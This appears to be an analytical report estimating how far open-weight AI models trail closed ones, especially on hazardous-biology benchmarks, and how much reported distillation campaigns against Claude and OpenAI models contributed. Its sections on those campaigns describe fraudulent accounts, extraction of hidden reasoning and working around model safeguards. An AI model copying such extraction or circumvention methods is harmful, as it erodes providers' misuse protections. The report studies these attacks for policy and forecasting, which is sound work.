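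Better reasoning applied to existing knowledge seems the most likely of the four hypotheses, because open-weight models were already trained on the literature and distillation transfers reasoning better than anything else. Ordinary biology probably adds something, particularly in practical work. Direct transfer is likely to be small when the teacher refuses consistently. The chemistry result is the main reason not to be confident, because 40% is a lot to recover from teachers with working safeguards.

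### A safe experiment

Researchers could test these hypotheses without using anything dangerous. They would choose a harmless subject with its own facts and practical lore, such as growing orchids, and train two versions of a base model, one with text on that subject and one without. Both would then go through the same set of distillation runs:

| Training text | What the comparison would measure |
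|---|---|
| The student's own correct answers | The effect of extra training without a teacher |
| The teacher's mathematics and programming | General reasoning |
| The teacher's biology, with orchids left out | Transfer through ordinary biology |
| The teacher's answers about orchids | Direct transfer |

Every run would need the same amount of text and questions of similar difficulty. *Imprinting* (2026), a study of how a teacher's behaviour affects its students, matched its teachers by starting from 16,364 science and technology questions, keeping only those that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and giving each student the same questions. Repeating the orchid experiment this way with a stronger and a weaker teacher would show whether the teacher's ability matters or only the practice.

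The researchers would test each student with and without reference material in the prompt. A student that fails only without the material is missing facts, and one that fails either way has trouble reasoning or understanding the material. For troubleshooting, experienced growers could check each step of the advice. A long test is also easier to write and publish when the subject is harmless. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 5 points on HPCT.

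The main weakness of the design is that expense would keep most such models small. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as stand-ins partly because its models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The effect of leaving out a subject may also change with size. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the missing subject more in larger models. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are bigger and would save the cost of training new ones, but they lack dual-use biology, so using them would mean working with the material that the experiment is supposed to avoid.

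## Estimating how much of the catching-up distillation explains

Nobody outside the companies could run an experiment like this on the leading open-weight models, because it would require their training data. Most of the evidence about what those models learned from closed ones comes from American developers who say that Chinese companies copied their models. That evidence is good enough to show that distillation happened on a large scale, but it is much harder to work out how far behind open-weight models would be without distillation.

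### The reported campaigns

Anthropic published its first figures in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and software tool use, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

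Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and similar clues, some of which pointed to individual staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On 12 February, OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. In the memo, as quoted by The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. OpenAI also said it had detected new methods of hiding this activity, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

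The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure at 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. By then, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training.

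On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of having distilled American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax among them. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

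On 30 September, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators had been trying since early July to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports a peak of 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but did not say how many attempts worked.

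Two other allegations have much weaker support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven. The Information's anonymous sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this.

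### What the accused companies say

Moonshot has given the most direct answer, denying that Kimi K3 came from distillation. In July, the White House accused the company of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

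DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times about Anthropic's June accusation, and Zhipu AI did not respond to Axios about Graphistry's suggestion. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the American accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He says distillation is common in the industry and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The first point is true but doesn't address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

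### Whether the campaigns involved biology

Anthropic does not list biology among the targets of any of these campaigns. In February it mentioned bioweapons only to explain why losing a model's safeguards would be dangerous.

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in September. It said that in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help another model achieve dangerous capabilities in biology even when the exchanges contained little biology. The Frontier Model Forum makes a weaker version of this argument, that scientific reasoning gained through distillation may affect fields relevant to weapons.

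Anthropic's finding fits the hypothesis that student models mainly learn to reason better with knowledge they already have. But Anthropic gave no scores and did not describe the experiment, so readers can't tell whether the effect was large or whether mathematics alone would have produced it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It could publish the size of the effect without revealing anything hazardous.

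### The volume in proportion

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers usually measure training data in tokens, so the table converts exchanges to tokens by assuming 2,000 tokens of useful output per exchange. The last column compares the number of exchanges with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities to smaller models.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Multiple of 800,000 |
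|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 26 billion | 16 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.2 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 189 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 29 |
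| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 15 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 4 |

The total is about 206 million exchanges, or 413 billion tokens at about 2,000 tokens per exchange. That is 1.7% of the 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's pre-training (its initial training on general text). The share would be 0.4% at 500 tokens per exchange and 9% at 10,000. The higher figure is conceivable, because Anthropic later said it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, although that count presumably includes the prompts.

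The volume of distilled exchanges is very large compared with the data used in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and use tools. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than three times DeepSeek's 800,000 post-training examples. Distillation could therefore plausibly supply most of the examples a model learns reasoning from, but it could replace only a small part of the general text the model gets its knowledge from.

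But the number of useful examples must be smaller than the number of exchanges. When Claude works as an agent, one exchange is often a single step, and a long coding task may take a hundred steps. If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from tasks of that length, they would represent 1.5 million tasks. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. On the other hand, Anthropic can count only what it detected on its own service, and SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers. Nobody has published a comparable total for OpenAI's or Google's models.

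### Other causes of catching up

Open-weight developers would have made some progress without distillation, because they have obtained more computing power despite US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which considerably delayed the release. A Chinese blogger attributed V4's inability to process images to shortages of computing power and money. Computing power therefore still limits these companies, and distillation doesn't remove that limit. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

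Training also takes less computing power as methods improve, but estimates of the rate vary a lot. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues examined known improvements from 2012 to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In small models, they could account for a total efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to improvements that help more as computing power grows.

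At those rates, a developer that matches a closed model six months later needs between 50% and 82% of the computing power used for the original (4^−0.5 and 1.5^−0.5). A company with a tenth of the leader's resources would still not have enough.

Followers also benefit from published research. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and others could copy the method without contacting an American company. Open-weight developers can also distill from one another's models, usually with permission. This makes distillation from closed models harder to trace, because a company that never queried Claude may have trained on the outputs of an open-weight model that was distilled from it. These companies can also all train on much the same public web pages, scientific papers and code.

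Developers' own reinforcement learning also contributes, as DeepSeek showed with the comparison model it trained without R1's outputs. Closed models can help with this work even when nobody trains on their answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to research model designs. A Chinese company that loses access to Claude may therefore lose engineering help as well as training data.

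Finally, some of the catching-up may not be real, because developers may have trained their models to do well on public tests. Similarly, according to a White House memo of April 2026, distilled models match the originals only on "select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this claim is out of date and gives the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

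### Ways to attribute the progress

Provider logs are the best evidence of who collected what. They can show which subjects a company was interested in, when it started, and how it reacted to a new release. They sometimes also show what happened afterwards, as when SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Usually, though, a provider can't see whether the other company trained on an answer, and it can never observe how good the resulting model would have been without distillation. The logs are also private, so outsiders have to trust the provider's attribution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector.

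Outsiders can look for similarities in models' outputs, such as shared phrases, shared mistakes or a model that claims to be Claude. An unusual mistake that appears in only two models is fairly good evidence of a connection, but the connection could be indirect. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not included them deliberately. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on China, nevertheless describes R1 as the result of a distillation attack. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. Even a proven connection wouldn't show how much the student gained, because a model can pick up a teacher's style without its abilities.

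To measure the gain, researchers have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's data. DeepSeek's comparison found that distillation recovered between 43% of the gap on graduate-level science and 78% on competition mathematics. If a developer applied the same method to a leading open-weight model, the result could be converted into months:

gap without distillation = gap with distillation ÷ (1 − share recovered)

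Epoch AI measured a gap of about 8 ECI points in early 2026, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. If distillation had closed 43% of the gap that would otherwise exist, that gap would have been 14 points, or 12 months, and distillation would account for about five months of catching up. If the share were 78%, the gap without distillation would have been 36 points, or 31 months. The best open-weight model of spring 2026 would then have been at about the level of GPT-4 from 2023 without distillation, which is hard to believe. If the share were 10%, distillation would have saved less than a month.

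The 43% comes from DeepSeek's experiment, not from measuring Kimi or GLM. The student in that experiment was trained on R1's complete reasoning and, at 32 billion parameters, was far smaller than its teacher. It is a little reassuring that Kaunismaa and colleagues got a similar figure, about 40%, for hazardous chemistry, where the teachers had safeguards. But both experiments used students much weaker than the leading open-weight models, which had presumably already learned some of what a teacher could offer.

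The last approach is to see what happens when a company loses access to its teacher or can no longer obtain the reasoning traces. If distillation matters a lot, the company's next models should fall further behind, especially in the subjects it had been copying. Comparing these with other subjects helps to separate the effect from a general change in the pace of AI:

effect = change in lag in copied subjects − change in lag in other subjects

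Suppose the lag in coding grows from five months to eight after the cut-off, while the lag in a subject that nobody copied grows from six to seven. The estimated effect is three months minus one, or two months. But if distillation also improves general reasoning, the cut-off would lengthen the lag in the other subject too, and the estimate would be too small.

Anthropic's new defences may provide such a test. Anthropic told the press in October that they had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. But companies can switch to another teacher model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did, and they still have the transcripts they collected before. Models already in training would also show little effect. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in October, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the same time, so the change can't be counted as evidence.

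### Decisive or secondary?

The accused companies' behaviour is a good reason to think distillation is decisive. If Anthropic's account is right, they paid for thousands of accounts, rebuilt their networks after each ban and moved to new Claude models within a day. Companies short of money and computing power wouldn't do this if they could get similar results from their own training. They collected far more examples than DeepSeek had needed for large gains in reasoning, and they concentrated on coding and agent work, where much of the commercial value lies. Just Security concluded from the disclosures that Chinese developers' apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

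The benefit may also compound. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation not only copies today's abilities but also improves a developer's starting position for later models. A better model can write training problems, grade answers and help with research. An experiment with a single round of distillation would miss these later gains.

However, the lag has not shrunk as reported distillation has increased. The exchanges that Anthropic reported rose from about 16 million in February to 190 million in the September report, although some of the increase may reflect better detection. In the comparison based on 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. By Epoch AI's measure, Llama 3.1-405B had already brought open-weight models level with closed ones in the summer of 2024. The size of the lag alone can't show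 how much distillation contributes, because progress at the closed frontier may have sped up, and open-weight models may have fallen much further behind without distillation.

The failure to imitate ChatGPT broadly in 2023 suggests that a company also needs a strong model of its own before it can make good use of a teacher. If GLM 5.1 beats closed models at some cyber tasks, as Lebovic believes, Zhipu AI's own training must account for part of that. In biology, Beam matched other open-weight models on pathogen questions without learning its reasoning from a closed model.

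Distillation probably saves the leading open-weight developers a few months in general ability, and more in coding and agent work than in other subjects. Five months is a reasonable high estimate. The agencies may be right that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but that wouldn't mean their models would be years behind without it. Distillation probably helps less with written questions on hazardous biology than with general ability, since the campaigns mostly targeted other subjects and closed models often refuse these questions. Anthropic's unpublished research is the main reason to doubt this.

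### Countermeasures and their costs

Providers try to detect distillation from patterns across many accounts, because a single request usually looks ordinary. They ban accounts, share information about the operators and sometimes ask users to prove their identity. They also make their models' outputs less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has restricted what new accounts can change in an earlier conversation. OpenAI has strengthened its protection of hidden reasoning in similar ways.

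Safeguards against misuse can also make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. GLM-5.3 was still very capable at hacking. This episode suggests that biology safeguards would also hinder direct copying, but only if all the leading providers have good ones.

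Anthropic's changes also affect ordinary users. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that some developers had to update their software to work with the changes, and that Anthropic's filters may block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it considers false alarms that rare. The company says it has also given up significant revenue.

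Measures against distillation may affect researchers more than most users. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method used in adversarial distillation also has benign uses, including generating data and grading other models' answers. A researcher who runs hundreds of biology questions ten times each on a closed model produces repetitive traffic like a distiller's. Hiding a closed model's reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model solved a problem or guessed what the test's author wanted.

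The US government has mostly proposed to punish distillation by foreign companies rather than restrict the technique. The White House memo of 23 April accused foreign entities of deliberate copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to a summary from Fudan University, it calls for more information-sharing between government and industry, and for exploring ways to hold the companies accountable. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions, KEYT reports.

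So far, the accusations mainly concern breaches of the providers' terms of service, and no court has established the facts. Sanctions would therefore depend heavily on evidence that only the providers and the government have seen. Sanctions could also affect American businesses and researchers who use the accused companies' open-weight models, even though the White House says it supports open weights and legitimate distillation.

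Export controls on access to models are less targeted. The June restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence for access by any foreign person, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

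## Projecting the gap forward

New defences against distillation, chip shortages or a new training method could all change how far behind open-weight models are a year from now. A forecaster can predict the size of the lag, such as five months at the end of 2027, or the date on which an open-weight model will reach a level that a closed model has already reached. The size of the lag helps to judge whether a policy such as export controls is working, but the date is more useful to anyone with a deadline. For example, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026 to make suppliers screen DNA orders. The bill's supporters would presumably like it to take effect before a much more capable open-weight model comes out.

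The wait for an open model to match today's best closed model equals the lag that evaluators will measure for that model on the day of the match, so today's lag does not directly forecast that date. If the lag is six months now and growing by three months a year, the wait will be eight months, because the lag will have grown by two months by then. *How far behind are open models* points out that people usually want this forward-looking figure, but evaluators can measure only the backward-looking one.

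The time open-weight models take to catch up can also differ a lot from one level to the next. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Claude Fable 5 already had 60, and no one could have predicted from that 3.4-month lag how long open-weight models would take to gain the other nine points. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 a score of 60 in August. By then, GLM-5.2's published score had risen from 51 to 53, so 60 was a slightly easier target. Even so, open-weight models had come close to Fable 5's June level in about two months. A new edition of the index in October, with different tests, put them much further behind again.

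### Whether the lag is shrinking

The clearest sign of a shrinking lag comes from AISI's cyber tests, where the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But a constant lag of six and a half months would fit both ranges. The 2025 range comes from internal tests that AISI hasn't published in detail, and the 2026 range is based on only two open-weight models.

Epoch AI's estimates of the gap seem to show the opposite, but the differences between them mostly reflect Epoch's choice of subject. Its estimate was three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, about seven in September and six to seven in October. The September figure is for furniture assembly and the October one is for cybersecurity, and Epoch changed its method between the two earlier estimates.

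Comparing mismatched estimates can just as easily create a false narrowing. Zhang writes that the gap has narrowed considerably and cites Epoch AI for a lag of six months to a year. The cited work appears to be an August 2025 analysis of models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, which trail the frontier by longer than the best open-weight models do. Comparing that figure with the four-month estimate from May 2026 would suggest a large narrowing, but the two figures describe different sets of models.

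Over longer periods, the lag has both shrunk and grown. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which follows a single machine-learning benchmark, found that open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. DeepSeek's R1 then arrived only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since R1. It grew on the public and the private benchmarks separately, which makes the finding more credible, although developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves.

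The timing of releases makes all of these series noisy. When Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it was 6.0 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch AI's scores. Five weeks later it was 9.5 points behind the new GPT-5.4 Pro. At 14 points a year, the extra 3.5 points equal three months, about as much as the whole apparent improvement in AISI's figures.

To establish a trend, one evaluator would have to test several generations of open-weight models with the same questions and the same rule for deciding when they have matched a frontier model. Nobody seems to have published such a series for hazardous biology. Until someone does, it seems best to assume that the lag has no trend and to project it as a wide range.

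### A simple model of the gap

A small equation can help with thinking about what would make the gap grow or shrink. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that nobody has fitted to data. If g is the gap in points between the closed frontier and the best open-weight model, then its yearly change is:

dg/dt = f − a − kg

The closed frontier rises by f points a year. Open-weight developers gain a points a year from their own work and another k × g from distillation, so the further behind they are, the more they gain from copying. The gap stops changing when those two sources together match the frontier's pace, which happens at:

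g = (f − a) ÷ k

With f = 15, a = 7 and k = 1, the gap settles at 8 points, or 6.4 months of progress at the frontier. These values were chosen to reproduce Epoch's average gap from early 2026. With k = 0, nothing offsets the difference in speed, and the gap grows by 8 points every year.

If the gap starts at g₀ and settles at g*, then after t years it is:

g(t) = g* + (g₀ − g*) × e^(−kt)

The table starts each case from an 8-point gap and follows it for a year.

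| Change | Gap after one year | Lag after one year | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 6.4 months | 8 points |
| Distillation half as effective (k = 0.5) | 11.1 points | 8.9 months | 16 points |
| No distillation (k = 0) | 16 points | 12.8 months | Keeps growing |
| Faster closed frontier (f = 20) | 11.2 points | 6.7 months | 13 points |
| Faster unaided progress by open-weight developers (a = 11) | 5.5 points | 4.4 months | 4 points |

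When the closed frontier speeds up, the score gap grows by 40% in a year, but the lag in months barely changes because the frontier now gains more points each month. Whether open-weight models seem to have fallen behind that year therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months. Making distillation half as effective eventually doubles the score gap, but less than half of that increase appears in the first year.

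In this model, a developer that relies on copying never overtakes the frontier. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, and the distillation term approaches zero. If the developer's own progress is slower than the frontier's, the gap then widens again. Raising k to 5 would shrink the gap to 1.6 points but not close it. Open-weight developers can overtake closed ones only if a is larger than f, meaning that they improve faster by their own efforts. Once they are ahead, the equation no longer makes sense, because it would have them losing ability by copying a weaker model. Students have surpassed their teachers in some experiments, but by adding ability of their own, which counts toward a.

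The equation treats progress as smooth, although releases come in steps, and assumes that students learn from the frontier instantly, although training takes months. It also assumes that doubling the gap doubles the benefit from copying. Research on teachers that are too far ahead of their students suggests that the benefit grows more slowly than that, in which case a developer that falls far behind would find it harder to recover. The parameters a and k also aren't really independent, since a developer can use a distilled model to speed up its own research.

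The value of k also reflects more than distillation. Copying published methods and hiring people who know them help a developer more the further behind it is, just as distillation does, so their effects would look the same in the data.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that many combinations of values produce the same gap. A steady gap of 8 points fits a = 7 and k = 1 as well as it fits a = 13.4 and k = 0.2. Distillation supplies 8 of the 15 points that open-weight models gain each year in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If all distillation stopped, the gap after a year would be 16 points in the first case and 9.6 in the second. Forecasters can estimate f from the scores of closed models and the total rate of open-weight progress from the scores of open-weight models, but they can't tell from these scores how much of that progress comes from distillation.

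In principle, how fast the gap shrinks after a shock could distinguish the two cases. Suppose a new closed model raises the gap from 8 points to 13. Six months later, the gap would be 11.0 points with k = 1 and 12.5 points with k = 0.2. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than Epoch's margin of error, so a forecaster would need to see several such shocks, or an actual interruption in distillation, to tell the cases apart.

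The equation also shows that "the gap without distillation" has no single value, because it depends on how long developers have gone without a teacher. DeepSeek's result for graduate-level science implied a gap of 14 points if nobody had distilled. With k = 1, the gap reaches 14 points nine months after a complete cut-off and then keeps growing.

### Trying the method on past dates

A forecaster in 2025 could have estimated when open-weight models would catch up by adding a lag to the date when a closed model first triggered biological safeguards. Lags of 4 and 10 months cover most of the range that evaluators have since measured. Claude Opus 4 triggered Anthropic's stricter safeguards in May 2025, which gives a predicted match between September 2025 and March 2026. ChatGPT agent triggered safeguards in July, which gives a range of November 2025 to May 2026.

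Epoch AI's index provides a rough check of these predictions for general ability. It has no score for ChatGPT agent, so the table uses GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month. The table also includes o3, the strongest of these models on the index before GPT-5. A match here means an equal or higher estimated score.

| Closed model | Release | Predicted match | Open-weight match | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
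| o3 | 16 April 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | September 2025 to March 2026 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | December 2025 to June 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8 months |

The prediction for Opus 4 was too late because Opus 4 was not at the frontier of general ability. It scored 143.4, below the 147.3 of o3, which came out the month before. A lag measured from the frontier will usually be too long for a model that was already behind it. If a score within 1.2 points counts as a match, DeepSeek's R1-0528 caught up with Opus 4 in six days.

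The two successful predictions don't independently test the 10-month figure, because it comes partly from later measurements of the same generation of models. A fairer test uses only what a forecaster knew at the time. Epoch AI published its three-month estimate in October 2025. Adding three months to GPT-5's release date predicts a match in November 2025, more than five months too early. Epoch's looser matching rule might have counted an open-weight model before K2.6, which would reduce the error.

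Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is another possible starting point. Marshall and colleagues note that it reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Google added safeguards as a precaution. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index in May 2026 still scored lower, so a forecast based on a four-month gap would have failed for this model too.

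None of this shows when open-weight models matched these systems in hazardous biology. Opus 4 refused so many of SecureBio's questions that its scores are a poor target. The best early evidence is for o3, and it depends on differences of a point or two. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on unwritten know-how and troubleshooting in August 2025. The version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained specially for biology scored a point above o3 on one test of know-how. Under a strict definition of a match, a forecaster could find one after four months or find none, depending on which result they use.

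For 2026, SecureBio's scores for closed models can be compared with the open-weight scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but only roughly, because two organisations ran the tests.

| Test | Closed model and score | Best open-weight score by November 2026 | Result on a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (routine methods) | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 56.2% | Kimi K3: 59.3% | Match after about 3 months |
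| HPCT (high-concern pathogens) | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 64.7% | Beam: 61% | No match after 7 months |
| World Class Bio (rare expertise) | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 56.2% | Kimi K3: 47.9% | No match after 11 months |

Two of these results could easily change. GLM-5.2, which came out about two months after GPT-5.5, scored 60.7% on HPCT. A four-point gap on a 100-question test could be chance, so a loose rule would count GLM-5.2 as a match. Reflection also marked refusals on HPCT as wrong answers and used a July 2026 release of the test, three months newer than SecureBio's results.

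GPT-5.2's score on World Class Bio excludes the roughly 16% of questions it refused. Counting those as wrong would lower the score to about 47%, and Kimi K3 would then have matched it in under eight months. The graders also differed, with Reflection using a majority vote of three open-weight models.

Even with these doubts, a forecast of 4 to 10 months looks too narrow for hazardous biology. Open-weight models seem to have caught up on routine methods in slightly under 4 months, but they may be taking more than 10 months to catch up on rare expertise.

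### Events that would change the trend

As a test saturates, f falls towards zero for that test, and a projection from its scores will show open-weight models catching up. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT and parts of LAB-Bench among the public tests that developers use most. If those tests saturate at about the same time, many safety reports will simultaneously show that open-weight models have caught up, whether or not they have.

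Closed developers can also restrict access to their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills and gave it only to vetted partners. Teran calls this the first such decision by a major laboratory since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. Restricting a model makes it harder to distil, which should lengthen the lag. But most outside evaluators can't test it either, so the closed frontier may look less capable than it is and the measured lag may shrink. The restriction may not hold, as reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview appeared within days.

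Access restrictions could affect biology more than other subjects. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, only through a programme for trusted users. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a biology research benchmark, with the largest gains in designing materials for molecular cloning. If the strongest biology models are restricted in this way, measuring the lag from public chatbots will underestimate it. Teran also expects private data to widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. Her examples are specialised drug-design systems, so her prediction may apply less to language models, unless their developers start buying laboratory data on the same scale.

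Open-weight developers can delay or stop publishing weights. In August 2026, Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that selected security partners had controlled access during that time, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

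A two-week delay adds little to a lag of about six months. It matters more as a precedent, since a developer that accepts a short delay over hacking risks might accept a longer one over biology. Forecasters should also measure the lag from the release of the weights rather than from the announcement.

A developer that stops publishing altogether would have a larger effect. Teran reports that Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones to make money. The effect depends on how good the next-best open-weight model is. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the best alternative on Epoch's index would have been at about the level of GLM-5.1, which scored 1.7 points lower. That would have added about a month and a half to the lag. Losing several leading developers at once would add much more.

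Data filtering has a similar weak point. It could lower *a* for hazardous biology without affecting general ability, but users can choose whichever open-weight model is best, so one strong developer that doesn't filter is enough to keep the lag short.

Limits on distillation would lower k, and limits on chips would lower a. Teran finds that American export controls have had little effect so far on the pace of AI development abroad. The controls also don't restrain American open-weight developers such as Reflection, which used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam and says the results were still improving with more computing power. If other well-funded companies publish weights, open-weight models could improve faster even while Chinese developers lose access to the models they distill from.

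A new kind of training can also widen or narrow the gap. OpenAI's reasoning models widened it in 2024, and DeepSeek closed much of it within months by publishing its own method. A single skill can change quickly, as GLM-5.3 shows. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu AI kept the underlying model from GLM-5.2 and trained it more, on a wider range of tasks. Its score for building exploits rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company had not intended so large an increase, and a forecast based on GLM-5.2's score would have missed it.

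That jump probably wouldn't transfer directly to biology. The same article describes GLM-5.3's results on general knowledge as less impressive, and biology experiments take far longer to check than exploits do. Automated laboratories could speed up that checking. In one project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Teran thinks systems that design molecules, test them and retrain on the results are likely to be the most transformative development of the next two to five years. Companies with laboratories and private data would benefit most, so open-weight models would probably fall further behind at first.

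### Stating a forecast that can fail

"Open-weight models will soon catch up in biology" can never be wrong, because it doesn't say on what test, by when or how close counts. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* takes a better approach to a related question and ends with nine predictions that events could prove false. A forecast of the gap can do the same if it settles the details in advance. Here is an example:

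| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The score of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, counting from 1 December 2026 |
| Test | The 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2, with SecureBio running every model in the same way |
| Matching rule | A model whose weights anyone can download scores at least as high, with refusals removed |
| Range | Even odds by 1 August 2027, and an 80% chance that the match falls between 1 March 2027 and 1 February 2028 |
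| Conditions | SecureBio keeps the questions unchanged, and at least two of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba keep publishing their best weights |
| What would count against it | A match before March 2027, or none by February 2028 |

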